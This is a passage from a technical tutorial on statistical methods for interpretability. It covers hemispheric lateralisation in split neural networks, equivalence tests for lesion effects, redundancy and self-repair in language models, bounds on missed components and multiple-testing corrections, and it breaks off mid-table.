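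Direction and degree are therefore separate claims. Taking the absolute value of each D does not solve the problem, because estimation error makes absolute values positive even when the true difference is zero. If each D has a standard error of 2 points and no network is lateralised, the average absolute difference will still be about 1.6 points.

A better method is to use half of the prompts to decide which hemisphere is dominant in each network, and the other half to measure how dominant it is. If the two halves show opposite directions, the second measurement counts as negative.

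| Network | D on first half | D on second half | Second half, in the direction fixed by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | −17 | −19 | 19 |
| 3 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | −24 | −18 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | −22 | −24 | 24 |

The average D on the second half of the prompts is 0.3, but it is 20.7 when measured in the direction fixed by the first half. Without lateralisation, each value in the last column would be equally likely to be negative or positive. The test is one-sided because the first half has already fixed the direction, so p = 1/64, or 0.016. The two halves must be independent, so variants of one sentence template should all go into the same half.

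Two hemispheres with different starting weights are unlikely to end up exactly equal, so a test for any difference between them will detect trivial ones if given enough prompts. The size of the aligned difference therefore matters more than its p-value. Random splits that mix units from both hemispheres show how large a difference to expect from an arbitrary division of the network. Whether a behaviour is lateralised is also a separate question from which hemisphere it favours. In AlexNet, for example, a reliable division of edge and colour detectors between the two branches doesn't require the colour detectors to form in the same branch in every training run.

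### Both hemispheres, the connection and a control

Lesioning both hemispheres at once is an important condition that lesioning each in turn leaves out. The four hypothetical networks below answer four-option questions, so guessing scores 25%.

| Network | Intact | Left lesioned | Right lesioned | Both lesioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left hemisphere does the work | 90 | 30 | 88 | 25 |
| Either hemisphere is enough | 90 | 85 | 86 | 25 |
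| Both hemispheres are needed | 90 | 28 | 27 | 25 |
| Most of the work happens elsewhere | 90 | 85 | 86 | 81 |

The second and fourth networks have identical scores after single lesions, and both have a laterality index of 0.11. Only the double lesion shows that one network can't do the task without its hemispheres, while the other barely needs them. If all information has to pass through the hemispheres, the double lesion should reduce the score to chance, so it also tests whether the lesions work as intended.

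If the hemispheres are connected, lesioning only the left one also changes the input to the right. The resulting drop in performance therefore combines the loss of the left's own contribution with the disturbance to the right. Researchers can measure each hemisphere alone by also cutting the connection. Because the cut itself may reduce performance, the test also needs a condition in which the connection is cut but both hemispheres are intact.

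If the researcher trained the hemispheres to specialise, a control network should have the same architecture and lesions but the same training objective on both sides. The researcher then tests whether D is larger in the specialised networks than in the controls. With five of each, there are 252 ways to label five of the ten networks as specialised, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. Five training runs per group are enough for this comparison, but not for a two-sided test of direction within one group.

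### A two-sided controller for an arm

Rinaldo, Friedman and colleagues (2024) used most of this design in *Left/Right brain, human motor control and the implications for robotics*. Their network controls a simulated arm with two bones and six muscles. Each hemisphere has two layers of five neurons, and a weighted sum joins the two sides before the output. In some versions the hemispheres also exchange signals through a connection modelled on the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the halves of the brain.

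Rinaldo and colleagues made the hemispheres specialise by training them on different objectives. The "dominant" side minimised muscle activity and squared distance from the target, which favours efficient movement. The "non-dominant" side minimised absolute distance and the size of its weights, which was meant to favour stability. They first checked these objectives in one-sided networks. The network with the dominant objective was about 17% faster at reaching a target. The network with the non-dominant objective stayed on target about 50% longer when holding a position against outside forces.

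Rinaldo and colleagues then trained two-sided networks from ten random seeds and lesioned them. Without a connection between the sides, the specialised hemisphere suited to each task outperformed both hemispheres of the unspecialised control, which in turn outperformed the unsuited hemisphere. The order reversed between tasks, as a double dissociation requires, and the control makes it unlikely that one side had a built-in advantage. They published significance tests for comparisons of the intact models but not for these lesion results, although ten seeds would have allowed a p-value as low as 0.002.

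Half a network produced such poor movements that, after each lesion, Rinaldo and colleagues froze everything except the output layer and trained that layer for one more epoch (one pass through the training data). The scores therefore show what the remaining hemisphere can support with a retrained output layer, rather than what the original network lost, so this is closer to a test of sufficiency than of necessity. They did not lesion both hemispheres together, which would have shown how much the retrained output layer could achieve by itself.

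In the connected networks, shallow lesions, which cut off a hemisphere's input, did much more damage than deep lesions, which cut off its contribution to the output. Rinaldo and colleagues suggest that after a deep lesion the disconnected hemisphere still sends useful signals to the other, whereas after a shallow lesion it sends corrupted ones. Specialisation on the reaching task also appeared weaker with deep lesions, so a researcher who used only those might have underestimated it.

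Cutting only the connection between the hemispheres barely affected reaching after retraining, but it greatly reduced time on target in the holding task. The non-dominant hemisphere was better at holding, yet it apparently relied on signals from the dominant one. A behaviour can therefore be lateralised to one hemisphere without that hemisphere carrying it out alone.

Specialisation didn't always improve performance. Specialised networks reached targets faster than unspecialised ones when the networks had no connection, but more slowly when they were connected, and both differences were significant (p < 0.001). The specialised connected network held its position longest, but its lead over the unspecialised connected network was not significant (p = 0.169).

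Using small networks limits how far these results generalise. In larger two-sided networks, one hemisphere often became strong enough to dominate the other, and regularisation then pushed the weaker side's weights to zero. Rinaldo and colleagues treated this as an obstacle and used small networks to avoid it, but such dominance is also a form of lateralisation, in which one side does everything.

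*Inhibitory Cross-Talk Enables Functional Lateralization in Attention-Coupled Latent Memory* (2026) describes a similar collapse in a network with two memory banks and two kinds of input. Each bank specialised in one kind when the banks inhibited each other, but the right bank handled both when the coupling was excitatory. The two kinds of input then scored −0.82 and −0.93 on a separation index where negative values mean the right bank dominates. Tested separately, both would look strongly lateralised, so the interaction test is needed to show that the banks don't specialise in different inputs. The collapsed network also had a lower task loss than the specialised ones, so good performance isn't evidence of a division of labour.

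### Fine and coarse labels

In *Deep learning in a bilateral brain with hemispheric specialisation*, Rajagopalan, Rawlinson and colleagues (2022) built image classifiers with two hemispheres for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 fine classes, such as "seal" and "shark", grouped into 20 coarse ones. They trained the left hemisphere on fine labels and the right on coarse labels, froze both, and then trained two output layers on the combined features. The table gives average accuracy over five seeds for ResNet-9 and VGG-11 hemispheres.

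| Network | ResNet, fine | ResNet, coarse | VGG, fine | VGG, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hemispheres, unspecialised | 68.80% | 78.82% | 53.05% | 66.42% |
| Two hemispheres, specialised | 71.35% | 80.71% | 56.09% | 71.57% |
| Two separate unspecialised networks, outputs averaged | 72.15% | 81.80% | 57.81% | 70.68% |

The specialised networks beat the unspecialised two-sided ones in all four comparisons, by 1.9 to 5.2 points. Rajagopalan and colleagues attribute this to specialisation, but they also trained the specialised hemispheres separately and the unspecialised ones together. Separate training may account for much of the gain, because two separately trained networks without any specialisation did best in three of the four comparisons (last row). A closer control would be to train two unspecialised hemispheres separately, freeze them, and join them in the same way as the specialised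 pair.

These accuracies don't show whether either behaviour is lateralised in the joined network. Rajagopalan and colleagues tested the fine-trained hemisphere alone on fine labels and the coarse-trained one alone on coarse labels, but a laterality index compares the effects of lesioning each side on the same behaviour. Heat maps of the image areas that influenced each decision suggested that the left hemisphere used more local features and the right more global ones, and that features trained for one kind of label often helped with the other. That overlap is unsurprising, since an image's fine label determines its coarse one. Zeroing each side's features in turn in the joined network and measuring both accuracies would show how much of this specialisation remains.

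Imposed specialisation also differs from specialisation that emerges by itself. Rajagopalan and colleagues cite an earlier master's thesis in which the two hemispheres had different settings but shared a single training objective. The hemispheres specialised, but the network had no advantage over the baselines.

### Why damage to both sides is worse

People who lose tissue on one side of the brain often have mild symptoms, while damage on both sides can be devastating. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues investigated this in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* (2013), using a network that learns the names, appearance and other properties of 48 objects. The network has one hidden layer for each hemisphere, with 90% of the possible connections within each layer and 10% of those between the two. The left layer has all the possible connections to the verbal output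 layer, and the right layer has about 80%.

Schapiro and colleagues randomly removed connections from ten trained networks, either equally from both sides or from one side at twice the rate, so that the total damage was about the same. Even completely disconnecting one side had a fairly small effect, while the same amount of damage spread over both sides was much worse.

They explained the difference mathematically in a simpler network without recurrent connections. To match a name to a picture, the network needs both to produce similar patterns in its hidden layers. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the patterns, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If a fraction R of a side's incoming connections survives, the similarity on that side falls to about R times its original value. The signals on that side also become weaker, so it has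 less influence on the total. With R_L and R_R surviving on the two sides, the left's share of the total is R_L/(R_L + R_R). If the original similarity was 1, the overall similarity becomes

(R_L² + R_R²) / (R_L + R_R).

| Share of all connections removed | Damage on one side | Damage on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

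As damage to one hemisphere increases, the combined pattern's similarity to that of the intact network falls at first and then recovers, because a badly damaged hemisphere contributes too little to distort the combined pattern. A partial lesion of one hemisphere can therefore cause more distortion than a complete lesion. Researchers who compare left and right lesions should match the extent of damage and include complete lesions.

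The hemispheres in this simpler network are only labels, because every hidden unit connects to the same inputs and outputs and the network trains exactly as it would with one undivided layer. One-sided damage was still milder, so this pattern isn't evidence of real hemispheres. Confining damage to an arbitrary half of the units would also produce it.

Removing whole units is more informative. In the network without real halves, it made no reliable difference whether a given number of units was removed from one side or from both (the smallest p-value was 0.689 across three lesion sizes). In a recurrent network with no connections between the sides, removing units from one side did less harm than removing them from both (p < 0.0001). This suggests that separation mattered in the second network, although a large p-value in the first doesn't prove that the two kinds of damage were equivalent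 there.

Schapiro and colleagues also compared left with right lesions, treating each trained network as one observation. Naming depended more on the left hemisphere (p < 0.0001), as expected from its extra connections to verbal output. For matching words to pictures, the left-right difference was small, with a p-value of 0.062 with no retraining, 0.003 with one epoch of retraining between successive lesions and 0.045 with ten. Only a test of the interaction between task and lesion side compares the two tasks, so the 0.062 result doesn't justify concluding that naming is lateralised and matching isn't.

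Some evidence from patients fits the model's account that the two hemispheres share the work. *The impact of bilateral versus unilateral anterior temporal lobe damage* found a mild, general impairment of semantic knowledge after damage to either the left or the right anterior temporal lobe, the area the model represents.

### Words on the left, faces on the right

Plaut and Behrmann (2011), in *Complementary neural representations for faces and words*, trained a two-hemisphere network to recognise 34 faces, 40 words and 9 houses, drawn at nine sizes. Each hemisphere had 64 intermediate units. The network also had to activate a "language" unit for each word, and only the left hemisphere connected to these units.

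Plaut and Behrmann then removed six neighbouring units at a time from one side. Lesions on the left, among units that handle the centre of the visual field, impaired word processing most and face processing somewhat. Lesions at the matching place on the right impaired face processing most and word processing somewhat. Each side contributed to both behaviours, but to different degrees. Plaut and Behrmann attribute this pattern to competition. Word processing develops near the language units, and face processing shifts towards the other side because words and faces need incompatible features.

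The language units connect to the left hemisphere, and this wiring determines the direction of lateralisation, so finding words on the left is a consequence of the design. The shift of faces to the right is more interesting because no connection required it. Plaut and Behrmann report that the pattern held when they changed the random starting weights, but they give no test across networks. A useful control would be to connect the language units to the right hemisphere instead, which should reverse both preferences. Connecting them to both hemispheres would show whether words and faces still separate, in a direction that varies from run to run.

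Behrmann and Plaut also tested a prediction of the model in people. They studied three adults who had lost the ability to recognise faces after damage to the right hemisphere, and four who had lost fluent reading after damage to the left. The first group also had mild but reliable difficulties with words, and the second with faces. This supports graded lateralisation in the brain, though with only seven patients.

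### When the hemispheres belong to the brain

Some recent results about language models and the left hemisphere concern the human brain, not parts of the models. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024), in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, used the activations of 28 language models to predict brain activity in English speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. The smallest model, GPT-2, predicted activity about equally well on both sides of the brain. Larger models gave better predictions for both sides, but the predictions improved more for the left. The left-right difference rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.89, p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰). That p-value assumes the models are independent, although they come from only eight families.

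Their follow-up, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026), measured the asymmetry at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. It emerged during the same part of training as the ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but its rise did not match progress in arithmetic, bracket matching or reasoning. The pattern was similar in two Pythia models, and in French and Chinese listeners. This match in timing suggests which ability is involved but doesn't establish a cause, because many things change together during training.

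In both studies, "left" and "right" refer to the listeners' brains. The models are not divided into halves, and neither study lesioned any part of them. Renumbering a model's units at random would leave the predictions unchanged, because the regression linking units to brain activity does not depend on their order.

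## Showing that a behaviour does not depend on a region

A researcher who has traced a behaviour to region A may also want to claim that it doesn't depend on region B. This claim needs an equivalence test, because a non-significant effect of lesioning B may only mean that there were too few prompts. The same problem applies to the circuit tests in which Shi and colleagues count a retained null hypothesis as a pass. Even if an equivalence test shows that lesioning B has a negligible effect, this may be only because another region can compensate for the loss.

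### A margin and enough prompts

An equivalence test starts with a margin Δ, the smallest lesion effect that the researcher would count as mattering. The test combines two one-sided tests. The first has the null hypothesis that lesioning B lowers the average score by Δ or more, and the second that it raises the average by Δ or more. If d is the observed lesion effect, s its standard deviation across prompts and n the number of prompts, the two statistics are

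(Δ − d) / (s/√n) and (Δ + d) / (s/√n).

With a large sample, each test rejects its null hypothesis at the 5% level if its statistic exceeds 1.645. Rejecting both supports the claim that the true effect lies between −Δ and Δ. Both are rejected exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies inside that range. The overall p-value is the larger of the two p-values and, as with a double dissociation, needs no correction for multiple testing.

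Suppose lesioning B turns 8% of answers from right to wrong and another 8% from wrong to right. Accuracy doesn't change, but the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, because 16% of them are 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. The margin is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.04 and both test statistics are 0.05/0.04 = 1.25, so p = 0.11. An observed effect of zero gives the smallest possible p-value, so with this much variation 100 prompts can't show that the effect is within the margin. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.02, both statistics are 2.5, and p = 0.006.

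The observed effect will rarely be exactly zero, even if the true effect is. The researcher therefore needs enough prompts to give the test high power, meaning a good chance of succeeding.

| Prompts | Largest observed effect that passes | Power if the true effect is 0 | Power if the true effect is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 400 | 0.017 | 61% | 41% |
| 550 | 0.022 | 80% | 54% |
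| 1,100 | 0.030 | 99% | 80% |

A margin of 5 points is lenient. In the earlier example, lesioning A lowered accuracy by 8 points and lesioning a typical random region lowered it by 5, so passing at this margin would show only that B matters less than a typical region. A margin of 1 point requires 25 times as many prompts, or about 13,700 for 80% power. Fewer are needed if the lesion changes few answers. For example, if it turns 1% of answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, the standard deviation is 0.14 and about 1,700 prompts are enough.

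The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone with 100 prompts and an observed effect of zero could then call 7 points negligible and pass the test.

An equivalence test on average accuracy also doesn't measure changes on individual prompts. In the example, lesioning B changes 16% of the answers, so B affects what the network does. B might help with plural sentences and hurt with singular ones, and the two effects would cancel in the average. To claim that B plays no part in the behaviour, the researcher should also show that the number of answers that change is below a set limit.

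### No changes in 300 prompts

If a lesion changes no answers at all, there is a simple way to calculate that limit. When the true rate of change is r, the chance of seeing no changes in n independent prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for r gives approximately

r = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the rule of three. No changes in 300 prompts means that the rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A single changed answer would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

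The rule assumes that the prompts are independent. If a researcher writes 300 prompts by filling in ten sentence templates, and all the prompts from one template behave alike, there are only ten independent observations. The limit is then 26%, as calculated earlier for ten unchanged answers. The rule also considers only the answers, which can stay the same even when the effect is large, so the researcher should run an equivalence test on the logit difference as well.

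A Bayes factor can also support the hypothesis of no effect. It is the probability of the data under that hypothesis divided by their probability under an alternative. Suppose the observed effect over the 400 prompts is zero, and the alternative is that the true effect comes from a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 8 points. The data are then 4.1 times as probable if there is no effect. With 100 prompts, the factor is 2.2. With 400 prompts but a standard deviation of only 2 points, it is 1.4, because small effects and no effect would produce nearly the same data. The researcher has to justify the alternative in advance, as with the margin.

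### When either region is enough

Lesioning one region at a time can miss redundancy, even when the measurements are precise. Suppose a network can perform a behaviour using either region A or region B alone, so that lesioning one changes nothing but lesioning both destroys the behaviour. With thousands of prompts, each single lesion would pass a strict equivalence test, and a researcher might conclude that the behaviour depends on neither region.

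Compare this with a network that needs both regions. The table scores the behaviour as 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't.

| Measure | Either region is enough | Both regions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of lesioning A | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of lesioning B | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of lesioning both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each region | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction term | −1 | +1 |

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. To compute it here, we disable both regions and restore them one at a time. A region's Shapley value is the average improvement from restoring it, over every possible order. In a network where either region is enough, the first one restored adds 1 and the second adds 0. In a network that needs both, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each region comes first in half of the orders, so its value is one half in both networks.

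With two regions, the Shapley value of A is therefore the average of two quantities that earlier sections treated separately: how much A can do without B (sufficiency) and how much the network loses without A (necessity). Averaging them divides the credit fairly between A and B but hides how they work together.

The interaction term restores that information. If E_A, E_B and E_AB are the effects of lesioning A, B and both,

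interaction = E_A + E_B − E_AB.

The interaction term is the effect of ablating one region plus the effect of ablating the other, minus the effect of ablating both. If either region is enough for the behaviour, the term is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. If both are needed, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1. If the effects add up, it is zero. A researcher can run all four versions of the network (intact, each region ablated alone, and both ablated) on the same prompts, calculate the term for each prompt, and put a confidence interval around the average.

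As with lesion curves, accuracy can make two regions look redundant when neither compensates for the loss of the other. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the logit difference and the rest of the network subtracts 1. The difference is 3 in the intact network, 1 after either lesion alone and −1 after both, so the network still answers correctly after either single lesion but not after the joint one. The interaction is −1 for accuracy and zero for the logit difference.

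*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for cases where several pathways can each produce the behaviour, and argues that incompatible explanations can then fit equally well. In the network where either region is enough, one researcher could keep only A and report that the behaviour is located there, while another could do the same with B, and both would have a successful sufficiency test. The paper recommends more targeted interventions, and the simplest one here is a joint lesion of A and B.

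Testing joint lesions takes much more computation as the groups get larger. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. If any one of three heads is enough to produce a behaviour, lesioning two leaves it intact, so testing every pair would miss the redundancy. Some redundancy is easier to find because it involves parts researchers have already grouped, such as the six vowel neurons in Llama-3.1-8B or the two halves of Schapiro and colleagues' network, where damage to both sides was worse than damage to one.

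### Networks that compensate for damage

In the simplest kind of redundancy, both regions work all the time. Language models also compensate through self-repair, in which later components change their output after a lesion.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how later layers respond when one layer is lesioned. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token while everything else stays the same. The total effect is the change in that logit when they lesion the layer and let later layers respond. They lesioned each layer by replacing its activations with ones resampled from 15 other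 prompts.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because a lesion also deprives later layers of an input. After one attention layer was lesioned, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. Together these responses restored about 70% of the lost logits in the middle layers. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where its linear relationship with the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance.

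A restoration of 70% can easily hide a real contribution. If a layer adds 2 to the logit, lesioning it will lower the logit by only 0.6. With a margin of 1 and enough prompts, an equivalence test would correctly report that the lesion effect is below the margin, even though the layer contributes twice the margin in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a component as unimportant because lesioning it does little. They also rule out dropout, which could teach a network to keep backups, as a necessary cause, because they trained this model without it.

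Lesioning an entire attention layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, lesioned single heads. They also used ordinary text from the models' training data instead of one narrow task. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but lesioning it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in many later heads across several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

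Part of this repair doesn't involve any backup component. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size, a step called LayerNorm in many models. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S is the divisor before the lesion and S′ the divisor after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

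Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, for a total of −0.21. A 2% change in the divisor is enough to produce the self-repair in the example above.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor used in rescaling shrank 91% of the time with resampling, 99% with mean replacement and 100% with zeroing. Zeroing can therefore make a head look less important than it is, although for many components it does more damage than other lesions. Holding the divisor at its original value removes this source of repair.

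Another part comes from later neurons that were partly cancelling the head's output. If a head adds 1 to the logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, lesioning the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved vary with the text, so a researcher who finds them on one prompt may have to look for others on the next. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

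Rushing and Nanda worry less about searches for important components than about exact measurements, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and will stand out even after losing part of their measured effect. This is reassuring for a claim that a behaviour depends on A, but less so for a claim that it doesn't depend on B, because B is by definition among the components with small measured effects.

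Why models repair themselves remains unclear. One idea is that each layer reduces whatever error remains in the current prediction, so a later head performs a task if an earlier one hasn't. If so, some functions should have more backups than others. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that heads that continue repeated text don't seem to be repaired, perhaps because they are needed on nearly every prompt.

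### Backups and counterweights

The Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small is a good test of whether joint lesions can find backup heads, because earlier researchers had already identified eight. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the model's heads in two ways, leaving out the three main heads that copy the name. Ranking them by the effect of lesioning each one in the intact model gave an AUC of 0.60, meaning that a randomly chosen backup head would outrank a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Ranking them by how much their effects grew once the three main heads were removed gave an AUC of 0.94.

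If A is the set of main heads and B is another head, the growth in B's effect is

(E_AB − E_A) − E_B,

which is the interaction term with its sign reversed. The large improvement shows how much a search that relies on single lesions can miss. It also depends on knowing which main heads to remove first.

A head isn't necessarily a backup just because its lesion effect grows once the main heads are removed. In the example where a neuron subtracts 0.7 from the logit in response to a head, lesioning only the neuron raises the logit by 0.7, so its lesion effect is −0.7. Once the head is removed, the neuron has nothing to subtract, so lesioning it has no effect. The neuron's lesion effect has grown from −0.7 to 0, although the neuron never supported the behaviour. A backup would have a clearly positive effect after the main heads are removed, so researchers should report that effect as well as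 the growth.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is of this second kind, in which opposition already present in the intact model weakens when the component it opposes is removed. On the Mary-and-John task, seven heads followed the paper's proposed relationship between lesion size and response, and all seven were counterweights. For these heads, the small total effect is accurate, because the intact model's prediction got little net benefit from the component and its counterweight together.

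### Bounding what a search has missed

A researcher who has searched a whole model may want to claim to have found every important component. Testing each component directly is often impossible. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, rank such components with an improved version of attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut described earlier, and then estimate how large an effect the ranking could have missed.

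The ranking method corrects two errors that can hide an important component. The first occurs when an attention head is already focused almost entirely on one position, so small changes have almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero. To correct this, the method recalculates the attention directly instead of relying on the gradient. The second occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so a small error in either can make the estimate far too low. To correct this, the method repeats the calculation with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation. Even with both corrections, the ranking may be incomplete.

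To calculate the bound, they set aside the components with the highest estimates, for example the top 1,024, and test the rest as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of components, including each with a small probability q.
2. Patch the whole subset with activations from another prompt, and record how much the score changes.
3. Repeat many times. For each component, subtract the average change in runs that left it alone from the average change in runs that patched it.
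4. Test the null hypothesis that the component's true effect is at least θ. The statistic is (θ − |difference|) / standard error, so a large value is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ.
5. Take the largest p-value among all the remaining components.
6. Find the smallest θ for which this p-value is still below 0.05.

The result is a 95% upper bound on the effect of any component the ranking missed. The procedure is computationally practical because each run provides information about every component. As in an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that an effect exists, which Kramár and colleagues note is unconventional.

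Using the largest p-value requires no correction for multiple tests. If some component has an effect of at least θ, the procedure can go wrong only if that component's own test wrongly rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, the bound is wider when there are many components. For one component with a difference of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 + 1.645 × 0.01, or about 0.026. Among a million components with no effect and the same standard error, the largest difference would typically be about five standard errors by chance, so the overall bound would be about 0.066.

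The estimate in step 3 assumes that the effects of different components add up. Kramár and colleagues show that when pairs of components interact, the estimate is off by q times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. Suppose either A or B is enough for a behaviour, and patching both lowers the score by 1. Patching A lowers the score only when the subset also includes B, so A's estimated effect is q. Kramár and colleagues used q values of 0.01 and 0.03, which would make A look almost irrelevant. Higher values would reveal more redundancy, but they found that these gave worse estimates.

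The bound applies to single components, not groups. It doesn't correct for self-repair, because it measures the total effect after later components have responded. A component that matters on only a few prompts can also fall below the bound, since the procedure averages over prompts. Within those limits, the bound is a much stronger basis for saying "we found all the important components" than a list of gradients with a cut-off.

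### Looking for a second circuit

Another way to check for redundancy is to remove the circuit that a search found and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* did this for four models. The task was to continue "The bridge was inspected by the" with a word for a person and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word for a thing. The study measured a circuit's faithfulness as the share it recovers of the gap between the scores on these two prompts, so 1 matches the intact model and 0 means the circuit recovers none of the gap.

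The study first lesioned the 20 highest-ranked edges in each model, which reduced faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056. Lesioning any of the other sets of 20 high-ranking edges it tried left faithfulness at 0.58 or above. It then repeated the circuit search twice, once without the top 20 edges and once without the entire original circuit.

| Model | Faithfulness after lesioning the top 20 edges | Best circuit found without the top 20 | Best circuit found without the whole original circuit |
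|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.00007 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.00003 |

Neither search found a useful backup. This is better evidence than most circuit studies offer, but the second column adds little to the first. Keeping every edge except the top 20 is the same as lesioning the top 20, and the study had already found that this left almost none of the behaviour. A second search could succeed only if some of the surviving edges were counteracting the others.

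The result also may not extend to every part of the circuit. The connection from the input to the first MLP had one of the highest scores in the study. If a lesion cuts that connection, two later regions that could each produce the behaviour would both lose the information they need. The search would then find no backup, even though either region could replace the other in the intact network. To test for redundancy among later regions, the researcher would have to keep the early connections intact and remove only later parts of the circuit.

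The kind of lesion matters too. The study replaced the removed edges' activations with activations from the opposite prompt, so they continued to send evidence for the wrong kind of word. A backup would have to overcome that evidence as well as perform the removed edges' function. Replacing the activations with their mean would be a fairer test. The study also notes that finding a backup might require a different dataset or search objective, or that the backup might be spread over too many edges for its method to find.

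### What a claim about region B needs

To claim that a behaviour doesn't depend on B, the researcher should first run an equivalence test of B alone, with the margin and number of prompts fixed in advance. The researcher should then lesion B together with other regions and, for each partner region A, test E_AB − E_A, the additional harm from lesioning B once A is gone. This difference is 1 when either region alone is enough for the behaviour and 0 when B is idle, although E_B is 0 in both cases.

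The floor on accuracy also affects this test. If lesioning A already reduces the network to guessing, B will pass whatever its role, because lesioning B as well cannot lower accuracy any further. The researcher can weaken A instead of disabling it, or measure the logit difference instead of accuracy.

The researcher also has to choose the partners. Regions already known to support the behaviour are the obvious candidates. The researcher can find others by comparing each region's direct effect before and after lesioning B, as McGrath and colleagues did with layers. A region that contributes more after the lesion may be replacing B.

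Every joint test has to pass, so testing more partners doesn't increase the risk of wrongly declaring B irrelevant, but it makes a true claim harder to establish. If ten independent tests each have a power of 80%, the chance that all ten pass is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. For an 80% chance that all ten pass, each test needs a power of about 98%. With a standard deviation of 0.4 and a margin of 0.05, that takes about 990 prompts instead of 550. If all ten pass, the researcher can report that lesioning B changes accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, either alone or after lesioning any of the nine named partners.

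## Testing many regions, and choosing the region after seeing the data

A search for important regions differs from a test that region B doesn't matter, because any one significant result counts as a find. Extra tests therefore make false claims more likely, which is how a dead salmon's brain scan came to show active voxels. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matters to a behaviour and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, about 7 heads (144 × 0.05) will look important by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 99.9%.

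### Three corrections for 144 tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a head counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of one or more false positives, at or below 5% even if the tests are related.

A p-value calculated from B random draws as (k + 1)/(B + 1) can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1). For it to reach 0.05/144, B + 1 must be at least 144/0.05 = 2,880, so each head needs at least 2,879 draws. With exactly 2,879 draws, a head passes only if no draw matches its result. With 999 draws, no head can pass, however important it is.

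The extra draws take little compute in a sign-flip test because they reuse saved scores. They don't help when comparing one head with the other 143, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/144. The head with the largest lesion effect always gets that value, and multiplying it by 144 to correct for the search gives exactly 1. Once a researcher has measured every head, the ranking is complete, and the differences between the heads' effects are more informative than a p-value.

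The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected heads. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and selects the first k heads. Suppose every p-value after the sixth exceeds its limit of 0.05k/m, and the six smallest of the 144 p-values are as follows.

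| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00035 | 0.00035 |
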